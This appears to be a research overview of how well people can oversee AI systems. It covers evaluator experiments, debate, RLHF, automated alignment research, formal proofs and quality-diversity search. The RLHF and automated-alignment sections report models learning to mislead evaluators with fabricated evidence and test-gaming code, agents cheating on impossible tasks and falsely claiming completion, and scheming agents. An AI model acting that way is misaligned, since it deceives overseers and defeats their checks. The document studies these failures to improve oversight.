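The second experiment gave people more time and outside sources. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read an answer from GPT-4 and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also got a list of AI-written questions to investigate, such as the exact meaning of a Lojban word. Such a list is close to an AI-written critique, but it directs people to where an error might be instead of naming one. The lists didn't help. People with them got 73% right, and those without got 74%.

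One reason may be that experts considered only about 40% of the AI-written questions likely to guide a non-expert well. Another is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. After their research, people in both groups were more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, probably because they found support for some of its claims and took this as support for its conclusion.

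Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen the model's answers. These results show that a non-expert with a search engine could judge most of these questions, so the 75% mark was not the limit of what people could evaluate. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the AI answers lowered anyone's score.

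### Debate

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018, hoping that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer the researchers assign it, whether right or wrong.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with either mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 judged factual claims about it more accurately after a debate than after a consultancy with a lone adviser. Judges with mainstream views fell from 65.5% to 52.6% accuracy when the adviser argued against their initial beliefs.

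The largest recent test is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Across five experiments, 507 people chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological development, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated the statements in three turns of at most 100 words each. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false general belief about the topic.

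| Percentage of correct judgments | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 51.3 | 48.8 |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| Debate, majority vote | 43.1 | 62.5 |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8 | 65.3 |

The three gains from debate are statistically significant, but the final scores are modest for a choice between two statements. If the debates had only made the single judges unsure enough to choose at random, their accuracy would have risen from 41.3% to 50%. More than half of their gain could therefore have occurred even if debate did nothing to favor the true statement. The group with one adviser started near 50%, so it had less room to improve this way.

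Voting did best, and discussion among the judges after a debate added nothing. Judgments made with a reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all judgments, but only 28% of judgments were that confident. An overseer could act on the confident judgments and look for better evidence on the rest. Replacing people with weaker AI judges was less reliable. The same kind of debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant.

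These results are compatible with the studies by Recchia and colleagues, in which assistance failed. An adviser with an assigned position is wrong half the time, so a judge who always trusts it is right 50% of the time, which is easy to beat. An adviser that chooses its own answer and is right 75% of the time is much harder to beat, and it is also closer to how people use AI. Carro and colleagues didn't test against such an adviser, and as of July 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published method that had beaten one with human judges and a leading model.

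### Training that makes wrong answers convincing

The models in these experiments had not learned from the people judging them, but developers often train models on human judgements through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect people's ratings, train a reward model to predict those ratings, and then train the main model, called the policy, to score highly with the reward model. If people sometimes approve wrong answers, the policy may learn to produce more wrong answers of the kind they approve.

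Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this on two tasks. In the first, the model chose one of two answers to a QuALITY question about a story and argued for it. Thirty-five freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, could consult the story and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the second, the model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could run the program and write their own tests.

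For the reading task, the researchers trained one policy with a reward model built from judgements of similar arguments, and another with a general reward model built from chatbot users' preferences. For the programming task, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that evaluators usually checked only a few simple cases.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
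|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval, in points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators approved, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time.

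The trained policies' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and their fabricated evidence was more believable. Their programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. In one example, the trained policy's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the untrained policy's passed 58.3%, but only the untrained policy's program failed the evaluator's first check. The programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

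AI-written critiques might help with errors like these. But Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most studies of AI help for evaluators had not tested it on subtle, misleading errors. They named one exception, William Saunders and colleagues' 2022 study of critiques.

#### Objections about the evaluators and the time

Evaluators had three minutes, but each story takes at least 15 minutes to read. The correct answers came from people with no time limit, so the stories could be evaluated given enough time. The false-positive rates therefore apply to hurried evaluators. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test people of different abilities or ask for judgments more detailed than right or wrong.

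In practice, though, people often evaluate in a hurry. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people had ten minutes to check whether a court case met a list of requirements, and the website marked any they hadn't finished as satisfied. With this kind of rule, a reviewer who runs out of time leaves the same record as one who checked and approved everything.

#### What a replication found

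In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a more serious objection, which concerns the training. They examined the code for the reading task and found that the reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story. It could therefore reward an argument for sounding good but not for being true. The policy received only a short opening section of each story during training, and GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of these openings did not contain enough information to answer the question.

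The policy has enough information to answer only 13% of the time. If it answers correctly in those cases and guesses in the rest, it gets about 57% right. That limit alone nearly rules out honest improvement, so making a better argument was almost the only way left to earn more reward.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, this time giving both models the full story. They also used a newer base model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to 50%. When they withheld the full stories again but kept the other changes, the policy learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. So the missing text explains most of the lost accuracy, but the older model or the lack of reasoning also contributed to the original result.

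The replication covered only one of the three settings and used only automatic scoring, so nobody knows whether people would find the new policy's remaining errors more convincing. The programming result also stands for now, although the training had cut off about a third of those problems too. The original evaluators did approve more wrong answers, but the replication undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF caused this.

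The original study's first author defended not showing judges the full story by noting that judges in earlier experiments had not seen the whole text either. Many real reviewers also see a summary and not the source. The study is therefore better evidence about training with judges who lack the facts they need to decide than about human feedback in general.

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in commercial products. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides supporting evidence that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to over 80%. On a test called Marketplace, RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements).

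### When the deciding fact is missing

The reward model's problem would have defeated a careful person too. Let x be everything an evaluator can see about an output, and let p(x) be the share of outputs with that appearance that are correct. The best an evaluator can do is approve when p(x) is above one half and reject otherwise, so

highest possible accuracy = average of max[p(x), 1 − p(x)]

If 100 answers look the same to an evaluator and 70 of them are correct, the evaluator can't judge more than 70 correctly. Extra time helps only if it gives the evaluator new information, such as a later page of the story, or lets them infer something from what they already had.

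The new fact also has to be one the evaluator would notice. The freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers could search the internet and still became more confident in its mistakes. For the AI Clinician, the patients' notes worked better because they included specific facts, such as a lung tumour, that were missing from the model's data. An overseer who can choose what information to request should therefore ask for whatever would look different if the output were wrong. A longer explanation from the same model may not include that information.

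### Automation bias

People who oversee agents have to judge a long stream of actions, plans and requests for permission, often while doing their own work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this makes them worse at oversight. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong. Another is approval fatigue, in which people who must approve step after step stop paying attention to what they are approving. Over time they also lose the skills they would need to spot a mistake, because the agent now does the work that maintained them.

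Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop that could make this worse. A tired overseer approves summaries that sound confident and are easy to skim. If developers treat those approvals as signs of success and train on them, the agent produces more such summaries, which are even easier to approve without thought. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility, in a position paper with no experiments of its own.

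They list more than 20 remedies, most of them drawn from earlier research on automation and human-computer interaction. The experiments described above provide some evidence on a few:

- **Recording a view first.** Overseers write down their own judgement before they see the agent's. Everyone in both experiments by Recchia and colleagues did this, and many still moved towards the model's wrong answers. No group skipped the step, so it may have helped a little.
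- **Questions that prompt thought.** An overseer might have to say what evidence would change their mind. The AI-written research questions were a related idea and did not raise accuracy.
- **Rewards for careful work.** Some of the freelancers earned an extra $15 for every correct answer, but they too became more confident in wrong ones.
- **More than one reviewer.** The votes in the debate experiment support this, provided that the reviewers judge separately.

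Other proposals include regular breaks, rotating people between tasks and having them practise without AI. Two new proposals, presented without tests, are to monitor whether overseers ask for more information when the stakes rise and to check whether an agent's style changes as its overseer tires. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may dislike systems designed to stop them relying too much on AI.

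A particularly useful proposal is to plant known errors in an agent's output and count how many the overseer catches. This checks overseers against known answers, as a sandwiching experiment does, but during everyday work. If an overseer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, their true detection rate is probably between 40% and 80%, a rough estimate but much better than none. The weakness is that people can only plant errors they have thought of. A policy trained on human approval may have learned to avoid exactly those errors, just as the programming policy stopped making the mistakes that evaluators usually looked for.

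### Approval from people an AI can persuade

Even an alert overseer may have to judge work that is argued for very persuasively. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader. People in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. AI moved them 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues, researched them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to charity.

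Much of the AI's advantage came from writing more and replying faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it.

The study showed that an AI can win agreement more effectively than skilled people can. When developers train an AI on people's approval, they reward this ability along with good work. But the study measured opinions and donations, which have no correct answer, so it doesn't show that an AI can talk people into approving a faulty program.

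Approval is evidence of quality only to the extent that overseers approve correct outputs more often than wrong ones. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct and overseers approve 80% of the correct ones. If they also approve 41% of the wrong ones, as evaluators in the reading task did before training, an approved answer has a 66% chance of being correct. If they approve 65% of the wrong ones, as evaluators did after training, that chance falls to 55%. But the overall approval rate rises from about 61% to 73%, which looks like progress to the developer.

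Limiting the length of an agent's argument for its own work, or asking people to judge the work before the agent argues for it, might reduce the problem. None of these studies tested whether either step helps people tell correct work from incorrect work. A developer could test this by giving overseers outputs from the trained model itself, on tasks with known answers, and counting how many wrong outputs they approve under each rule.

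## Sorting research tasks by how well people can check them

The evaluators in these experiments judged one answer or one program at a time. A company that hands a whole field of research to AI agents also needs to know which parts of that research people can check. In May 2026, Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, addressed this question for alignment research in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. If reviewers miss a mistake in alignment research, a developer could release a dangerous system.

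### Crisp, fuzzy and hard to supervise

Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have criteria clear enough for experts to agree on the result, while fuzzy tasks leave room for reasonable disagreement. Most tasks fall in between.

A task that is hard to define precisely can still be easy to supervise. Nobody can write down exactly what makes a picture contain a bus, but people recognise buses reliably, so they can supervise a system that looks for them. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise when people's judgements of the output are systematically wrong. Asking more judges helps if their mistakes are unrelated, but it doesn't correct a mistake they all make, and a model trained on their judgements learns that mistake.

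The table places one task from each of three fields. These placements are illustrations, not examples from the paper.

| Task | Crisp or fuzzy | Easy or hard to supervise |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine: choose a vasopressor dose for a patient with sepsis | Fuzzy, since doctors disagree about the right dose | Hard, since survival depends heavily on how sick the patient already was |
| Research: prove a given theorem in a language a computer can check | Crisp | Easy, with a program that checks proofs |
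| Writing: write 350 words on habits that lead to success | Fuzzy | Easy, at least for telling an essay from a refusal |

A small change to a task can change how well people can check it. Whether the sepsis patient was alive after 90 days is a clear-cut question. Bowkis and colleagues class writing in general as easy to supervise, which seems right for a single answer but too optimistic for habits that appear only across thousands of answers, such as OpenAI's goblins.

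Alignment research contains more fuzzy tasks than research on making AI systems more capable. Developers can measure a model's capabilities with a benchmark, but they can't safely give a powerful system the chance to cause harm to see whether it would. Researchers therefore study proxies, such as honesty tests, signals inside the model and experiments on weaker models, and judge what the results imply about the powerful one. Work that looks crisp also requires such judgements. For example, an agent that searches for a model's failures has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build a realistic test and how to interpret the results.

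### How honest work could mislead

The paper considers a plan in which each generation of agents helps human researchers study the next. Together they produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent is not scheming, or strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is high enough, the developer deploys that agent, which then helps assess its own successor.

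Bowkis and colleagues assume that the first agent isn't scheming and that nobody sabotages the research, but argue that the assessment could still be confident and wrong. In an output-level failure, a piece of research contains an error that reviewers miss. In an aggregation-level failure, every piece is correct within its stated uncertainty, but the people or agents who combine the pieces misjudge how those uncertainties are related.

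Agents already produce work that looks better than it is. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such tasks in 29% of samples. Testers can easily catch this because they know the tasks are impossible. People also make mistakes in research, so the argument depends on agents' mistakes being harder to spot than people's.

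The most convincing reason is that training on human approval removes the errors reviewers notice and leaves the others. Suppose an agent's papers contain 100 errors, of which reviewers would notice 80. If training removes 90% of the noticeable ones, 28 errors remain, and reviewers catch eight of them. The papers have improved, but reviewers now catch 29% of the errors instead of 80%, and could easily conclude from finding so few that few exist.

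Agents may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent testing a model might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested. Reviewers can learn to check file names, but models can sometimes identify a text's author from subtle clues, and a reviewer would have trouble checking for every such clue. Agents also produce more research than people do, which leaves reviewers less time for each paper.

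Another concern is that agents share training data and often the same weights, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Anthropic's research agents converged on a few families of methods, which is some evidence for this. Solutions for very advanced AI may also rest on arguments that people can't follow. This concern is more speculative, because people could still follow the methods that Claude agents found in the weak-to-strong experiment.

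Errors could spread further once agents design the measures of success as well as the methods. A flaw in a measure would affect all later research that optimises for it.

### Ten papers with one mistaken assumption

Bowkis and colleagues illustrate an aggregation-level failure with ten hypothetical papers, each providing evidence that the next agent isn't scheming. All ten assume the same theory of how agents behave. The paper gives no figures, but invented ones can illustrate how much the shared theory matters.

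Suppose the developer starts with a 20% suspicion that the agent is scheming, or odds of 1 to 4. Each paper reports a reassuring test result. An agent that isn't scheming would always produce this result, and a scheming one would produce it half the time. If the papers are independent, each one halves the odds. After ten papers the odds are 1 to 4,096, or a probability of about 0.02%.

Now suppose the shared theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong, the tests look reassuring whether or not the agent is scheming. The probability that a scheming agent passes all ten is then

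0.9 × (½)¹⁰ + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.101

The odds of scheming fall only to 0.25 × 0.101, which is a probability of about 2.5%.

| Weakness in the ten papers | Probability that the agent is scheming |
|---|---|
| None | 0.02% |
| Each paper has its own, unrelated 10% chance of being uninformative | 0.06% |
| All ten share one assumption that has a 10% chance of being wrong | 2.5% |

Taken alone, each paper is equally reliable in the last two rows. Its stated 10% uncertainty could be accurate, and a reviewer could approve all ten papers without making a mistake. But a developer who treated the shared assumption as certain would underestimate the risk about a hundredfold. More papers of the same kind would barely help, since even a hundred would leave the risk at 2.4%. A single study that cut the chance of the theory being wrong from 10% to 1% would reduce the risk to 0.3%.

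That study is possible only if somebody has noticed the assumption. Safety engineers can use Bayesian belief networks, diagrams that record how pieces of evidence depend on one another, but the engineers can draw only the links they know about. A developer could instead have an agent pick a few key papers, which makes the links simpler but requires trusting the agent's choice. Breaking the assessment into smaller questions, as many methods of scalable oversight do, still leaves questions such as how relevant an experiment on one model is to another model. Someone then has to recombine the answers, and existing methods mostly depend on this step being straightforward.

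A reader of the forum version of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* asked how the paper's model of research would bring in ideas from outside frameworks. The objection is useful because research groups that start from different theories are less likely to make the same mistakes. A developer could seek out such groups, though they may still have read the same literature and used the same AI models.

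### Carlsmith's case for experiments

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a more hopeful case in April 2025, in *Can we safely automate alignment research*. His goal is an AI system that safely does alignment research at least as well as top human experts. Its work should be much easier to check than the work of a system far beyond any human.

Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it. Some research only has to improve a number. In what he calls normal science, such as biology or physics, people also have to interpret results and choose good experiments. But they have a strong record of telling good work from bad, largely because experiments and mathematics settle many disputes. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or predicting the distant future, people can only think and argue, and they often keep disagreeing.

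He considers much of alignment research to be normal science. If a researcher claims that a detector catches lying models, for example, others can train models to lie and count how many it catches. If they disagree about why it works, their explanations will often predict different results in a further experiment.

Agents that were good at this empirical work could help with the conceptual part. They could run many experiments on debate and other forms of oversight, on how behaviour learned in one setting carries over to another, and on what happens inside a model. These experiments would give people better tools for judging research and the system that produced it. Carlsmith also expects companies to work hard on evaluation, because poor evaluation would slow profitable research too, but he warns that their solutions may arrive too late for alignment.

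Bowkis and colleagues are less reassured by the record of science. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed, without good evidence, that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. Later experiments and theories exposed that mistake, but a mistake in a safety assessment may first come to light when a dangerous system is released. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* makes a similar point about tasks that are "unsafe to verify", and treats whether alignment has reasonably safe and direct feedback as a central point of disagreement. A reader's reply to *Can we safely automate alignment research* adds that capabilities can ultimately be judged by measures such as revenue, but alignment only by people, whose judgement may be faulty.

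Carlsmith concedes that someone has to combine the experimental results into an estimate of risk, and that this is at least partly conceptual work. He is cautiously optimistic that human-level research agents won't require major conceptual advances that nobody can test. His argument is strong for the separate parts of an assessment but weaker for combining them. In the example of the ten papers, an experiment on the shared theory would help more than any number of further papers, as he would expect, but no experiment on the agent's behaviour would reveal that the papers shared a theory.

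### Clymer's case for generalisation

Joshua Clymer's *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do* (2025) answers the objection that people who can't do the research will only train agents to repeat their own bad opinions. Clymer proposes rewarding agents for how they reach conclusions, not for the conclusions themselves. Graders would score how an agent responds to evidence and whether it identifies the important uncertainties. They would choose questions they have no strong views on, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment, and avoid questions such as whether to ban guns. Developers would train several agents under slightly different conditions and put important decisions to the whole group.

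The hope is that good habits learned on questions people can grade carry over to questions they can't. Clymer suggests checking this by training agents without data from after 2020, then testing whether they forecast events better than people do and discover the key results of the following years.

He admits that an agent could instead learn to make its reasoning look sound to people, which would earn the same marks on the easy questions. He doesn't claim the training would fix this. The agents must already be trying to do their work properly, roughly as human colleagues do, and keep doing so as the work gets harder, perhaps by monitoring one another.

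Commenters found this condition too demanding. One pointed out that an agent may be able to tell original research from work that people know how to grade, and that preventing this would mean severely restricting what it knows. Another objected that the real danger is subtly flawed work, not obviously bad work. Clymer replied that agents trained to look for subtle flaws would find them, to the extent that people can identify them during training. His reply doesn't cover the hard-to-supervise case, in which people can't identify the flaws even when they look.

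Bowkis and colleagues raise the same difficulty. A developer might train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests and hope that it learns to design good new ones. If the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent learns to predict the results of bad tests, and the developer can't tell that this has happened without another way to judge the new designs.

Clymer's test on later discoveries is better than a grader's opinion because the answers don't depend on what graders find persuasive. But, like sandwiching, it can cover only questions that someone has settled.

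Agents that can do only some research tasks might still be valuable. One commenter estimated that agents able to do week-long machine learning tasks, but without interesting ideas of their own, could speed up safety research by five to ten times. If agents did a share f of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go 1/(1 − f) times as fast. A fivefold speedup would therefore require agents to do 80% of the work, and a tenfold speedup 90%, before counting the time people spend checking it. Another commenter doubted that such tasks make up that much of the necessary work.

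### A proof that nobody had to read

In November 2026, mathematicians had to judge an AI-written proof that was too long for anyone to read. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. At ten seconds a line, one person would need more than 23 working years to read it. The day after its release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct.

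Nobody had to read the proof because it is formal. Software checks such a proof exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, as Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. People still have to make sure that the proof establishes the right theorem and that the software works.

#### Checking the statement

The Riemann hypothesis takes one line to state in Lean. The hypothesis is that for every complex number s, if the zeta function ζ(s) equals 0 and s is not 1 or a negative even integer, then the real part of s is ½. The line comes from Mathlib, Lean's main library, where experts had vetted it long before the proof existed. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* counts 19 lines for everything the release claims to prove, including related results about other functions.

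Even a one-line formal statement can contain a mistake. In mathematics ζ has no value at s = 1, but every function in Lean has a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll, who built this part of the library, report in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) that the first formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis did not exclude s = 1. Two other mathematicians noticed the omission. It was harmless because the assigned value happens to be about −0.977. If the value had been 0, the formal statement would have been false even if the Riemann hypothesis is true.

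A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous than one that is accidentally false, because its proof passes every check, while a false statement has no valid proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) examines the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. Of 290 results with Lean code, around 38 have code that doesn't include the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a lesser result from the same paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with checked code could easily have assumed it did.

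Formal statements can also be long. Axiom Math's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. According to Xena, nobody its author had met claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. The best evidence that those definitions are right is that the proof works. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture needed more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. Both tasks are crisp, but a person checking either statement has much more to read than for the Riemann hypothesis.

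#### Trusting the checker

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. A placeholder for a missing argument, like the one an agent used in the proof-rewriting experiment, would have shown up as an extra axiom. A separate tool confirmed that the theorems proved were the ones intended. Two independently written checkers accepted the whole proof, one in 28 minutes and the other in just over three minutes. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, repeated the main checks on other computers and found no errors.

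Using several checkers protects against a bug in any one of them, but a flaw in Lean's logic could make them all accept a false theorem, much as one wrong theory could undermine all ten safety papers. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a 2026 spike in bugs that AI models helped find in Lean's central checker and others. Some people wondered whether agents would exploit such bugs instead of proving theorems. Breitner has not seen an agent try this without being asked, but he built con-leche, a checker with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. The proof assumes only that standard set theory is sound. It directly tests the assumption that the checkers share, so it adds more than another ordinary checker would have.

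#### What people still have to judge

The checkers show that the theorem is true but don't explain why. Rubinstein is writing an explanation for human readers, with help from several AI models. The second draft ran to 265 pages and still relied on 13 hypotheses that it did not prove outright. On 25 November, a team at Anthropic posted a proof of about 76,000 lines, which also passed the checks, and its length makes it more realistic to study. Checkers also can't decide which theorems are worth proving, so people have to.

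The main obstacle to using formal proof in alignment is stating precisely what to prove. Experts agree on a one-line statement of the Riemann hypothesis, but they have no comparable statement for "this agent is not scheming". Researchers can prove that software has a precisely defined property, but someone must still judge how much that property matters for safety. Carlsmith regards formal methods as less central to alignment research than experiments.

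### Tests of hard-to-supervise research

For hard-to-supervise tasks with known answers, Bowkis and colleagues suggest using either sandwiching or research that people finished after the agent's training cutoff. Researchers could give the agent the notes, code and intermediate documents from such a project, have it continue the work and compare its results with the human team's. Researchers could also have non-experts run the project with different arrangements of agents and reviewers, to see which reach the right answer.

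The Station's developers also used finished research to test whether agents could rediscover withheld findings. They measured how much the agents rediscovered, but not whether a reader without the original paper could have spotted the errors in the agents' reports.

For Anthropic's August 2026 experiment, the researchers deliberately chose ten alignment failures at the easier-to-check end of the scheme. They chose them partly because public benchmarks could measure success by proxy, which is not the case for hard-to-supervise tasks such as developing scalable oversight.

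Other proposals deal with correlated evidence. Researchers could test whether agents make good forecasts about sets of events that depend on one another. They could also have an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies, and score those studies by how well a second agent can predict the original conclusions from them alone. People would then have less to read and fewer hidden links to consider. However, if the original papers share a mistaken assumption, new studies that reproduce their conclusions perfectly will share it too.

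A more direct test would have one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while a second team, with its own agents, tries to find them. The first team could plant a single false assumption in ten otherwise sound papers, as in the example above. The second team would estimate the risk, and the researchers could check whether the estimate was closer to 0.02% or to 2.5%.

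## Searching for many different solutions and showing them to people

People may judge one kind of solution well and another badly, so a test of how well they judge needs varied solutions. AI agents often don't produce them. Anthropic's research agents, for example, converged on a few families of methods. Quality-diversity search algorithms keep the best solution of each kind, rather than only the best overall.

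### How MAP-Elites works

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe the best-known version, MAP-Elites. One of their examples is a search for fast robots:

1. The user chooses a score, such as speed, and a few descriptive axes, such as height and weight.
2. The user divides each axis into bands. Every combination of bands, such as "tall and light", is a cell.
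3. The algorithm generates some random designs, measures each one and puts it in its cell. If two designs belong in the same cell, the faster one stays.
4. It picks an occupied cell at random and makes an altered copy of the design there, or combines two designs.
5. It measures the new design and finds its cell. If the cell is empty or its occupant is slower, the new design takes the place.
6. It repeats steps 4 and 5 until time or money runs out.

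Suppose a tall robot with a speed of 8 produces a short one with a speed of 3. A search for the fastest robot would probably discard the short one. MAP-Elites keeps it if no other robot in its cell is faster, and its descendants may eventually be faster than the tall one. Mouret and Clune report that the algorithm often finds a better overall solution for this reason, although they describe their experiments as preliminary.

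Researchers usually measure success with the QD score, which is the total score of the solutions in all the cells. They now use the method for AI-written code. According to *GAE* (2026), a system called OpenEvolve has a language model rewrite programs and keeps the best one in each cell.

### Poems and stories scored by AI

A simulator can measure a robot's height, but there is no simple formula for whether a poem is dark or mysterious. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (Bradley, Dai and colleagues, 2023) describes QDAIF, a method in which language models write the variations, score them and assign them to cells.

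The poetry experiment used five forms (haiku, sonnet, ballad, limerick and hymn) and five tones (happy, dark, mysterious, romantic and reflective), for 25 cells. GPT-4 rewrote an existing poem in a different form and tone, matched the result to the closest form and tone, and rated its quality from 1 to 10. After 200 rounds, the QD score was 130 out of a possible 250. The score was 76 when GPT-4 wrote 200 unrelated poems, and 99 when it rewrote the same starting poem every time.

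The search still left some cells empty, including some for limericks. Telling GPT-4 which form and tone to aim for helped, but then the search did only about as well as asking for a new poem of a randomly chosen form and tone each time. Mouret and Clune had already noted that a user who can directly produce a solution for any chosen cell can go through the cells one by one and doesn't need MAP-Elites.

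Bradley and colleagues tested human agreement on short opinion pieces and on stories about a spy and a politician, but not on the poems. The raters were some of the authors and their colleagues, who didn't know which method had produced each text. Two people rated each text from 1 to 5 and sorted it into one of three categories, for example romance, horror or neither.

The AI's category matched a rater's 73% of the time, as often as the two raters matched each other. But the benefit of the search was much smaller by the raters' scores than by the AI's, which put QDAIF clearly ahead of every alternative. On the human version of the QD score, QDAIF got 0.772, compared with 0.767 for a fixed prompt with no search, and the fixed prompt's texts had a higher average quality (4.1 against 3.9). The human score is coarse because it covers only five texts from each run, so a real difference in variety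 might not show up in it.

Later work has mostly improved the automatic scores. *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation* (2026) reports a QD score 41% higher than QDAIF's on creative writing, but not whether readers would notice the difference. In *Evolve to Inspire*, Inch, Chaiyapattanaporn and colleagues (2025) tried QDAIF on images and found that the AI models could not consistently place the images in cells. They instead rewarded images for being far from their nearest neighbours, as measured by a separate image model. This produced more variety, but about one image in 100 strayed from the prompt.

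People may also find it hard to judge variety separately from quality. For *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), three people rated sets of five stories for each of 30 prompts. One method's stories scored only 1.8 out of 5 for quality. People rated these stories as less diverse, relative to the other methods' stories, than an automatic measure did. The study suggests that people hesitate to call a set of bad stories diverse.

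#### Options for a decision maker

*QD-Rec* (Ishida, Makino and Sugiura, 2026) applies the idea to decisions such as which company to buy. The companies are fixed, so the method searches for different reasons to buy them. A language model writes a reason, and a judge model checks whether it is new compared with the three most similar reasons in the collection. A new reason is added. One that isn't new is added only if it beats the most similar existing reason in a blind comparison.

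With Walt Disney as the buyer, the full method collected 214 recommendations, which the judge model scored 2.9 out of 10 on average. A simpler version collected 85, with an average of 2.4. On children's books, where the score was the reader's own star rating, the full method and two simpler versions scored about the same. Readers had rated the books without seeing the reasons for the recommendations, so the ratings don't measure how good those reasons were. Ishida and colleagues argue that comparing varied options helps people more than a ranked list does, but they measured the quality and variety of the options, not the decisions people made with them.

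### Axes from human judgements of similarity

Someone has to choose the axes, and a designer may not know which differences matter to people. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, learn the axes from simple comparisons. A person sees solutions A, B and C and says whether B or C is more like A. A model gives each solution a position on a map, and training adjusts the positions to fit the answers. If the person chose B, the error to reduce is

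error = max[0, m + d(A, B) − d(A, C)]

Here d is the distance between two solutions and m is a margin. With a margin of 1, if B is 2 units from A and C is 2.5 units from A, the error is 0.5. The error reaches zero once C is at least 1 unit farther from A than B is. MAP-Elites then uses the directions on the finished map as its axes.

In a test with a simulated robot arm, a program answered the similarity questions using the true position of the arm's tip. The final collection had a QD score of 56.4. The score was 74.8 when the algorithm received the true axes, and at most 18.3 for methods that learned axes without feedback. Asking all the questions at the start lowered the score to 31.8. Early solutions are mostly poor, so judgements about them are a weak guide to the differences between good ones.

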